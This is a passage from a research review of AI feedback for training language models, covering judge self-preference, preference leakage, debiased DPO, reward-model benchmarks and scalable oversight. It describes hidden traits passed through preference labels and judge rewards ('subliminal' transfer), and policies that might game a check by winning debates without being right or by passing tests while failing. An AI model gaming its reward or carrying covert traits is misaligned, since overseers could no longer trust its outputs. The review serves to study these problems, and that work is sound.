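Qwen and Yi are equally biased, but the obvious method makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair because Qwen writes better answers. The average preference is 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard with an AI judge.

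Judges may prefer their own family's answers largely because they find the text more predictable. On average, a judge gave each token of its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens from other families. Controlling for this in a regression shrank the family preference by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it matters for RLAIF, where both answers usually come from the same policy. A preference for one family can't favor either answer in that case, but a preference for predictable text still can.

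The bias also varies between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Two weaker Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. A correction for one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

### Preference leakage

Developers often use one strong model to write training data and the same model, or a related one, to judge the model trained on it. The trained model picks up the style of the model that wrote its data, and the judge then rewards that style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained three copies of Mistral 7B, each on a different teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. All three teachers then judged every head-to-head comparison between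 two copies.

The leakage score measures how much the win rate between two student models depends on which of their teachers judges them. If GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% of the time when Gemini judges, the score is 20%.

| Teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
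| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread. However, the score can't show which of two judges is biased, and both large values involve Gemini. Either Gemini favours its students much more than GPT-4o and Llama favour theirs, or GPT-4o and Llama have such similar preferences that their biases cancel.

Further tests with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini varied the link between judge and student.

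| How the student is related to its judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It imitated the judge's answers | 23.6% |
| It imitated a model that had itself imitated the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| It imitated another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| It imitated a model from an earlier or later series of the family | 2.8% |
| It trained with DPO on the judge's labels | 5.2% |
| It saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt, without training | −2.7% |

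In the DPO row, which is the important one for AI feedback, labels passed on less than a quarter as much of the bias as imitation did, probably because a labeler can only choose between answers the student already writes. This was a single round of training on fixed pairs, and a judge that scores new answers for thousands of steps could have more influence.

Judges don't seem to favour these students because they recognise them. They did about as well as guessing when asked to pick out their own students' answers. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so each teacher had left a detectable style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove that style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered the score nearly as much, and changing individual words lowered it a little less.

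Li and colleagues also tried to correct the judge's bias. On pairs that people had labelled, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student's answer than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points. It was 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias and 15.6 when GPT-4 was asked for its reasoning. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3. A developer who can't make that adjustment can at least test a policy with a judge unrelated to the one used to train it.

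### Can a label carry a hidden trait?

A classifier, at least, can detect style in the text, but a judge's labels might also pass on a trait unrelated to the answers it compares. Earlier research on *subliminal learning* showed that a model told to love owls can write lists of numbers that make another model prefer owls when it trains on them. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found this effect fragile. When a prompt was the only source of the bias, the effect appeared clearly in one of four models.

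A list of numbers can hold a lot of information, whereas a preference label is a single bit. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels are enough. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy, told to love cats, served as judge. For each list, a program computed

$$\Delta s=\log P(\text{list}\mid\text{cat prompt})-\log P(\text{list}\mid\text{neutral prompt}),$$

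and marked the list with the highest value as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. The first copy then trained on these pairs with DPO, and the researchers asked it to choose its favourite from five animals. They repeated the experiment with lions and pandas, and with all the labels reversed.

| Animal | Change in preference | Change with labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 points | −7.9 points |
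| Lion | +9.5 points | −3.7 points |
| Panda | +0.3 points | −1.1 points |

So labels can carry a trait, but this labelling method is close to the best case for doing so. It isolates the effect of the cat prompt, which no ordinary judge does. When the judge instead read two lists and named the one it preferred, the results were inconsistent. With cats, the policy trained on reversed labels favoured cats more than the policy trained on the original labels. Magistrali and colleagues also report that a second round of training strengthens the effect. Their tables support this when the policy is trained to imitate the preferred lists, but with DPO the effect weakened for all three animals.

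Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the subtraction. Their student models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words and were trained with GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The reward was the log probability that a judge assigned to the list. The judge was a copy of the student with a preference for one animal, and each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animals, 17 showed reliable transfer of the judge's preference after correction for the number of tests.

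The effects were small, typically changing the odds between the two animals by about 7%. The animals that students actually named shifted in only two settings, and neither shift is convincing given how many settings the researchers checked. There is good evidence, however, that the judge's preference caused the transfer. In two settings, the researchers scored every list with both judges and trained on the average, and the transfer disappeared even though the policy changed as much as before.

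Judges from the other model family did not produce reliable transfer in any setting, and neither did larger judges from the student's own family. The larger judges' scores still reflected their favourite animal, but they favoured different lists, which didn't move the student in the same direction.

Kim and Choi then made the judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 steps, the student's own style showed a reliable shift in six of twelve settings, four towards the style the judge preferred and two away from it. This is enough reason to be careful about training a model with a copy of itself as judge. It is weaker evidence about the judges described earlier in this report, because those judges write verdicts on quality, while Kim and Choi's measure how probable a text is.

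### Reward-model benchmarks

A more routine test of a judge or reward model is a benchmark of answers whose correct order is known. RewardBench, the first widely used one, covers chat, safety and reasoning, with pairs such as a correct program and a buggy one. It became less useful as models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used for training.

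*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It uses new prompts from people, while most other benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later use to evaluate their policies. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and their new scores correlated strongly with how well they worked in best-of-n sampling and PPO.

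That relationship may not hold for every kind of preference. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with their ranking in PPO, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two older data sets adapted to the same purpose had correlations of at most 0.14. Even the new benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which reward model to train on.

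Rater errors also limit scores on benchmarks made of human choices. If raters are right 80% of the time, a perfect model scores 80%, as the first table above shows. Low scores can also have other causes. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, ten language models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data all scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models also received each answer's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best reached 0.84. The human choices were therefore more predictable than the first result suggested, partly because of superficial features.

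### Are people the right standard?

Human labels are often wrong, though all of this treats them as correct. Raters hurry, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment, people with a few minutes per question accepted many wrong answers. Awuni and colleagues recruited three graduate-level researchers and excluded one for failing quality criteria set in advance. The other two still disagreed on a third of the pairs. Some disagreement comes from taste, since some raters like detail and others brevity, and some want a firm refusal where others want a helpful alternative.

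A label also leaves out the reason for a choice. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbots. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One chatbot answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and the user should check the latest sources. The rater chose the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The label would have been the same if the rater had known nothing about South Africa and just liked the tone.

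On questions like this one, an AI judge can be more accurate than the human raters. When it is, some of their disagreements come from the raters' mistakes, and training the judge to agree with the raters more often would make it less accurate. Where an answer can be checked against facts, the facts are a better standard than the raters' labels.

But much of what a reward model learns isn't factual, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who has just been bereaved. The developer is trying to measure people's preferences about this, so an AI judge that departs from them isn't correcting a mistake. The judge's own values come from the people who wrote its training text, earlier raters and whoever wrote its instructions, so using one changes whose preferences count. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and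 concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback on such subjective matters efficiently and without bias. It treats the choice of whom to ask as a separate question.

Because human labels have faults, there is reason to collect them more carefully, which makes each one more expensive. Few developers could afford a hundred thousand careful labels, but many could afford a thousand and use them to correct a much larger number of AI labels.

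### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. An AI judge labels a very large set of pairs and prefers the longer answer in 70% of them. People label a random sample of the same pairs. On that sample, the judge prefers the longer answer 68% of the time and people 58%. The judge's bias is therefore about 10 points, and the corrected estimate is

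$$70-(68-58)=60\%.$$

The human figure of 58% is already unbiased but comes from a small sample. The judge's rate was 2 points lower on that sample than on the whole set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly fewer pairs in which the longer answer was attractive. The correction adds those 2 points to the human figure.

Pooling the human and AI labels works much less well. If 20% of the labels are human and the rest come from the judge, the pooled estimate is $0.2\times58+0.8\times70=67.6\%$, so most of the judge's bias remains.

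The corrected estimate can be more or less accurate than one from the human labels alone, depending on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs. With a sample of 1,000, the human estimate of 58% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Almost all of the corrected estimate's error comes from error in measuring the judge's bias.

| Pairs on which judge and people disagree | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
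|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.4 points |
| 40% | 2.0 points |

In all three cases the judge's overall bias is 10 points. Correction makes a biased judge usable only if its labels are informative. In the last case they aren't, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

#### The debiased DPO loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. The quantity to correct is now the DPO loss. Let $\ell(\pi;z)$ be the loss of policy $\pi$ on a pair with human label $z$, and $\ell(\pi;\hat z)$ its loss on the same pair with AI label $\hat z$. The developer wants to minimise the average loss under human labels, and for any policy

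$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi;z)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z)-\ell(\pi;z)\big].$$

The first term on the right needs only AI labels, so a program can estimate it from a large number $N$ of pairs. The second is the bias, and needs pairs with both labels. Replacing the averages with sums over the data gives the *debiased DPO* loss:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi;\hat z_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\big[\ell_j(\pi;\hat z_j)-\ell_j(\pi;z_j)\big].$$

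The second sum runs over the $n$ pairs that both people and the judge labelled. The weight $w_j$ is needed when those pairs come from a different source, such as an old public data set. It is the probability that the model behind the AI-labelled pairs would write these two answers, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled pairs would. Pairs that the model is more likely to write than that source therefore count for more.

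The bracket is zero when the two labels agree. Let $h$ be the implied reward of answer A minus that of answer B, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(h)$ for a label of A and $-\log\sigma(-h)$ for a label of B. If the judge chose A and the person chose B, the bracket equals $-h$. Subtracting it adds $w_jh/n$ to the loss, which pushes the policy towards the person's choice.

The length example comes out as it should. Suppose A is always the longer answer, the policy can respond only to length, and all weights are 1. The loss becomes

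$$-0.70\log\sigma(h)-0.30\log\sigma(-h)+(0.68-0.58)\,h.$$

Its slope is $\sigma(h)-0.70+0.10$, which is zero when $\sigma(h)=0.60$. The policy learns the corrected preference of 60%, whereas ordinary DPO on the AI labels would have learned 70%.

The correction is linear in $h$, so it doesn't stop the gap from growing. If a rare kind of pair has few human labels, the corrected share can be below 0% or above 100% by chance, and the loss then has no minimum. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming bounded rewards. In practice, a developer would have to limit the training or the policy.

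The method needs several other conditions:

- The human labels must represent the people whose preferences matter, since the correction reproduces any bias those labels contain.
- The prompts in the two data sets must come from the same distribution. The weights adjust for different answers, not for different questions.
- The human-labelled pairs must cover the kinds of answers in the AI-labelled set. Otherwise a few pairs get enormous weights, or a bias goes unmeasured.
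- Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. A second method in the paper, based on IPO, drops this condition.

The judge doesn't have to be unbiased, but a better one needs fewer human labels. Xia and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost through estimation error, and the human sample's contribution to it depends on the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, divided by the number of human labels $n$. A judge that disagrees with people half as often therefore needs half as many human labels for the same guarantee.

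#### Results

Xia and colleagues tested the loss with AI judges they had deliberately biased towards the first answer for film reviews, the longer answer for Reddit summaries and the judge's own style for single-turn dialogue. With these biases, the judges chose the target answer only 63–67% of the time. By default, 20% of the data had target labels. The table shows how often the trained policy's answers won, as judged by the model that supplied the target labels.

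| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO with target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

Debiasing closed 55% of the gap on film reviews and about a third on summaries and dialogue. On summaries, it helped even when only 5% of the data had target labels, raising the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%. With an unrelated GPT model as judge, the gains on summaries and dialogue were slightly smaller. The dialogue gain is within the margin of error for both judges. Each figure comes from one trained policy.

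No people supplied labels for these experiments. The target labels came from a sentiment classifier for the film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks. This tests the statistics fairly, because the method needs only a trusted source of labels and a biased one. But each task's target labels came from a single consistent model, whereas human raters disagree with each other and with themselves, so the same number of human labels would probably correct the AI labels less.

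### Choosing which pairs people label

Debiased DPO uses human labels to measure the AI judge's errors. Human labels can also replace AI labels on the pairs where the judge is likely to be wrong, as they do for robot clips in PrefVLM. Suppose 30% of pairs are difficult, and the judge is right on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of difficult ones, while people are right on 90% and 75%. The judge alone gets 84.5% of labels right. If people label a random 30% of the pairs, accuracy rises only to 84.8%. If they label the difficult 30%, it rises to 89%.

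The gain depends on whether a program can tell which pairs are difficult. A judge's own uncertainty is the natural guide, but it won't flag pairs on which the judge is confident because of a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Difficult pairs are also hard for people. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.3 70B relabel Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, for which raters had recorded their confidence from 1 to 9. The model agreed with the raters least often where the raters had been least sure. Routing may therefore send people the pairs they label least reliably, in which case it would help to ask several people about each pair.

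Routing also conflicts with correction. If people label only the pairs on which the judge hesitates, the bias measured on those pairs is a poor guide to the bias in its confident verdicts. The 10-point bias in the length example is a fair estimate because the sample was random. To do both, a developer can have people also label some pairs drawn at random, or record each pair's chance of being selected and weight the labels accordingly. Xia and colleagues leave such selective labelling to future work.

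### Starting with easy pairs

Lin and colleagues' own method keeps difficult pairs but trains on them last. It also reduces the need for labels by creating pairs in which the better answer is known in advance. The model writes some answers with instructions to do well, some with instructions to do badly, and some with no such instructions. The reward model then trains in four stages of equal size.

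1. A deliberately good answer against a deliberately bad one.
2. An ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one.
3. A deliberately good answer against an ordinary one.
4. Two ordinary answers, which an AI judge compares.

Only the last stage needs a labeller. The assumed order in the two middle stages is sometimes wrong. GPT-4o judged it reversed in 11–15% of pairs written by a 2-billion-parameter model, but in only 1–3% of pairs written by a 32-billion-parameter model.

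The researchers trained policies with PPO on the resulting rewards. These are the win rates for Llama 3 8B against its untrained version, with GPT-4o as judge. All rows use the same number of pairs.

| Training of the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLAIF, two ordinary answers per pair | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Four stages, easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
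| The same stages, shuffled | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| The same stages, hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

When the stages were shuffled, the new pairs did no better than ordinary RLAIF, so nearly all of this model's gain came from the order. A plausible reason is that the reward model learns to recognize quality from clear pairs before it trains on noisy labels, and is then less likely to learn the noise. Reversing the order would have the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues say they don't fully understand how difficult pairs and label noise affect the result. The method also improved the 2- and 32-billion-parameter models on all three tasks.

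These win rates come from an AI judge comparing answers against an opponent that is easy to beat, and the paper reports no human comparisons. Answers written to be deliberately good may share a recognisable style, perhaps longer and more polished. A reward model that first learns from such answers could learn to reward the style as well as the quality, and GPT-4o might also rate that style highly. A few hundred human comparisons between the policy trained in ordered stages and the one trained with ordinary RLAIF would show whether people see the same improvement.

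## How far AI feedback can scale

AI labellers can extend human judgement in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can produce more labels for the same money, enough of those labels might improve the reward model, and AI labellers might also judge work that people can't. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. Cheap labels can be too biased to improve a reward model, and a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly is still wrong wherever people are wrong.

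### What a label costs

According to the 2026 figures in Lambert's book, a human label costs a dollar or more and an AI label costs under a cent. Labels from the strongest AI judges cost more than a cent. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, lists that model and Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, the two queries that cost Lee and colleagues 6 cents in 2023 would cost 2.3 cents. But judges now often write much longer reasoning. If a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each order of the two answers, the label costs 9 cents.

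Expert labels cost far more than AI labels. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers rate 135 research proposals, with four researchers rating each one. Each set of 15 proposals took a researcher 90 minutes to rate and another 60 to discuss with a colleague. That comes to about 90 hours in total, and only 92 comparisons passed the quality filters. At an assumed $100 an hour, each of those comparisons cost nearly $100. An AI judge that compared two proposals in both orders, reading 3,000 tokens and writing 5,000 each time, would cost 56 cents.

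The earlier example can show how much AI labels help on a fixed budget. In it, people prefer the longer answer 58% of the time, and the AI judge's rate is 10 points too high. A developer has $10,000, pays $1 for a human label and 9 cents for an AI one, and uses a random human sample to correct the judge's bias. The last two columns give the standard error of the estimated human rate, in percentage points, for a judge that disagrees with people on 10% or 20% of pairs.

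| Plan | Human labels | AI labels | Error, 10% disagreement | Error, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10,000 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Large audit | 7,000 | 33,300 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Small audit | 2,000 | 88,900 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| No audit | 0 | 111,100 | 0.14, plus a bias of 10 | 0.14, plus a bias of 10 |

The small audit does worse than spending the whole budget on human labels, though most people would probably choose it. Once AI labels are plentiful, nearly all the error comes from the audit. Even with free and unlimited AI labels, each human label would be only as useful as 1.3 human labels would be without AI labels at 20% disagreement, or 2.7 at 10%.

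This example involves estimating a single percentage, whereas a reward model has to learn about many kinds of pairs, and AI labels can cover kinds that a small human sample misses. A developer who accepts the judge's biases can also skip the correction, and Lee and colleagues' policies did about as well without it. But if the aim is to learn what people prefer, most of the money should still go to human labels.

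### More data and larger reward models

Bai and colleagues found that the accuracy of the reward models for Anthropic's 2022 assistant roughly followed

$$0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of helpfulness comparisons. With natural logarithms, ten times as many comparisons add 3.5 points and ten times as many parameters add 1.6. The formula didn't carry over to Reddit summaries, where behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The returns diminish in later work too. Under the square-root law that Aouad and colleagues propose, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only 40%.

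Few developers can buy millions of comparisons, but public forums collect them for free. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave about 15 million pairs, on which they trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They then measured the loss on 12 test sets of three kinds:

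- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written but irrelevant ones, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On tests with checkable answers, such as maths and code, larger models improved on more of the tests, while small ones improved little or not at all.
- On tests of subjective preference, neither more data nor a larger model brought a clear gain.

The last result is awkward because reward models are mainly meant to capture subjective preference. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style explains it. Their larger models were more neutral about style, while some of the subjective tests favour longer or richer answers. If they are right, the curve is flat partly because of how the tests score style.

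The source of the data mattered as well as the amount. With 800,000 pairs from each forum, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on RewardBench after training on StackExchange, 77.0 on Reddit and 69.0 on Quora. StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3, so people who vote on mathematics answers apparently reward much the same things as people who rate chatbots. Training first on forum votes also improved models that were later fine-tuned on ordinary preference data. The gains were largest when there was little of that data, exceeding 10% on some tests.

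Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models released in 2025, was trained on filtered preference data. Its developers assembled 40 million preference pairs, had people verify some of the labels, and had language models curate the rest using the verified labels as guidance. They trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million pairs they kept, and the models led seven reward-model benchmarks at the time. Based on their own ablations, the developers attribute the gains to the curation as well as the scale of the data.

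#### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Benchmark scores and low losses are only useful if the policy improves. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this with creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, labelled by votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before choosing a story while others gave only a verdict. Each judge compared new pairs of stories from a policy, and the researchers trained the policy on those verdicts with DPO.

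The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but the reference judge rated the policies trained by verdict-only judges higher in seven of eight matched settings. When the policy and judge had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge had at that point. The policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. Half-trained reasoning judges were less accurate than fully trained ones but sometimes produced better policies.

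The reference judge also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may favor the same kinds of answers as the smaller judges of that type. A limited follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive. The two types also differed in how they were trained, so the reasoning may not be the cause. It is safer to conclude that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to which judge to train with, as earlier work found for ordinary reward models.

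Size did help. Verdict-only judges kept improving the 4-billion-parameter policy even when they were larger than the policy.

### Can a judge train a policy stronger than itself?

The case for optimism is that checking is often easier than producing. Anyone can verify a completed sudoku, including people who couldn't have solved it. The judge doesn't even have to be very good. Suppose a policy answers 40% of questions correctly, and a judge shown one right and one wrong answer picks the right one 70% of the time. If the policy writes two answers to each question and the judge picks one, the share of correct answers rises to

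$$0.4^2+2\times0.4\times0.6\times0.7\approx50\%.$$

This calculation doesn't require the judge to be able to answer the questions itself. Lee and colleagues' small model improved a policy the same size as itself, and self-rewarding models improved for a couple of rounds.

The calculation requires the judge to be right more often than wrong on the pairs it compares. On questions where a popular misconception leads it to pick the wrong answer 70% of the time, the same selection lowers the share of correct answers from 40% to 30%, and more training lowers it further. An average accuracy above 50% isn't enough, because the policy gets worse on every topic where the judge is usually wrong.

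Checking work can also be as hard as producing it. To tell whether a literature review has left out an important paper, a judge has to know the literature. To compare two research plans, it has to predict what each would find. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto at Stanford in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote research proposals that were competitive with human experts' but was less convincing at evaluating them. Raychev and colleagues found that using judges larger than the policy helped, which is some evidence against the idea that judging stories is much easier than writing them, though it doesn't show that judging is harder.

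### Choosing between research proposals

TASTE, the source of the expert labels priced above, tests this kind of judgement directly. A language model wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions about AI safety, and researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. At first their preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion. It was about 77% on the final 92 pairs, for which they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores.

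None of the 19 models in the August 2026 test came close to that. Fable 5 did best with 60%, and the rest were within the range of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at other tasks. Even Fable 5's score could be luck, because if all 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60%. However, its accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort, which is some evidence that it did better than chance.

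The researchers' labels contain errors too. If the researchers are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement means each is right 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score only 87% against their labels.

Some of the models' errors had an identifiable cause. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about 4 correct answers on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Changing the order of the proposals also moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Faults like these may be easy to fix, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

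*TASTE* is a limited measure of judgement. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points, so the scores can't reliably rank the models. The labels record what researchers thought after about ten minutes per proposal, not which projects succeeded. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that ten minutes was enough for people or models to form a considered opinion.

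However, other tests point the same way. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models approved about 65% of unsound research proposals, whether soundness was judged from conference reviews or by experts who read only the proposal. A more aggressive prompt cut this to about 15%. But a score that gives equal weight to sound and unsound proposals rose only from 49% to 57%, so the models must also have started to reject many sound ones. The nonprofit METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

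Results are very different where success can be measured. AI agents at Anthropic developed methods for reducing ten well-defined alignment failures, and the best of these beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents could test an idea by checking whether it improved a benchmark score, but a judge of proposals has no such score to check.

### Getting more from a weak judge

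Researchers have tried three ways to supervise a system that is more capable than its judge: relying on what the strong system has already learned, giving the judge a list of faults, and having two systems debate in front of the judge.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the first in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model labels examples, with some mistakes, and a large model trains on those labels. The small model stands in for people, and the large one for a future system that people can't reliably judge. The large model usually becomes more accurate than the small one. It already has some notion of, say, whether a film review is positive, and that notion is easier to learn from the labels than the small model's scattered mistakes are. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the large model can learn the pattern instead.

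The student is scored by how much of the gap it closes between the teacher and a large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the model trained on correct labels 80% and the student 70%, the student has closed half the gap. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher reached about the level of GPT-3.5, with an extra loss term that reinforced its own confident answers. When the task was to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers, students typically closed only about a tenth of the gap. This task matters most for reward learning, and the result suggests that strong reward models can't be expected to correct weak labels on their own.

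Critiques help a judge find more flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that people caught about 50% more flaws in a summary when they were shown a model's critiques of it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to critique code. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. The model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, which is a good reason to keep a person in the process. A person can check a reported bug in a few minutes even when finding it would have taken hours.

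Debate applies the same idea to both sides of a question. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with debate. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

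The judges in that experiment lacked information, which a debater can supply by quoting the story. It is harder for debaters to help a judge who lacks ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues again found that debate helped when only the debaters had the text. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly. Both studies measured how often judges reached the right answer, and neither used the verdicts to train a policy by reinforcement learning. A policy trained that way might learn to win debates without being right.

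### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers no longer need a judge's opinion. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. The program may compare a final number with the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or use a proof checker to verify every step of a formal proof.

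Training often uses GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. If two of eight answers pass (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the average is 0.25, so the passing answers are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The tasks must therefore be hard enough that the policy sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. Preference labels don't have this limitation, since a judge can still rank eight failures.

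Verifiable rewards have taken over much of the training in mathematics, programming and following instructions with exact conditions, such as a word limit. They also suit tasks in which an agent uses a computer and a program can check the result. Lambert estimates that current large runs use around a million such practice environments. This kind of training has also grown relative to pretraining. By his figures, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and over 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model from October 2026.

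Flattery doesn't affect an automated checker, but the checker only checks what it was built to check. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Faulty reasoning can produce a correct final number. A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended question.

### Where preference training remains

Most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice, explanations, stories or a tactful email, can't be checked automatically. In December 2026, Lambert still lists preference training as one of three main post-training methods, alongside imitation and verifiable rewards. Developers usually train a single model with all three. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with checkable rewards, then used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in the final stage. At Alibaba, Wang, Lin and colleagues added WorldPM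 to the company's own GRPO training and report gains of 4% to 8% on internal evaluations.

AI has replaced people more in some parts of this work than in others. According to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, language models now write better answers for models to imitate than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find AI about as good as people at labeling preferences, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Language models also do much of the grading in evaluations, but people still have to create the benchmarks and the correct labels.

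Another alternative to preference labels is *on-policy distillation*, which gives more detailed AI feedback. The policy writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores each token. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives the token minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave it. If the teacher gives a token 40% and the policy gave it 10%, the reward is $\log 4\approx1.39$. A 500-token answer yields 500 rewards, while a comparison of two whole answers yields one choice. Lambert names Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with new forms of distillation. In some versions, one student learns from several teachers that specialise in fields such as maths or code. The student can become better overall than any single teacher, but the method only passes on abilities that some teacher already has. Developers therefore still need another source of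 reward to train the teachers.
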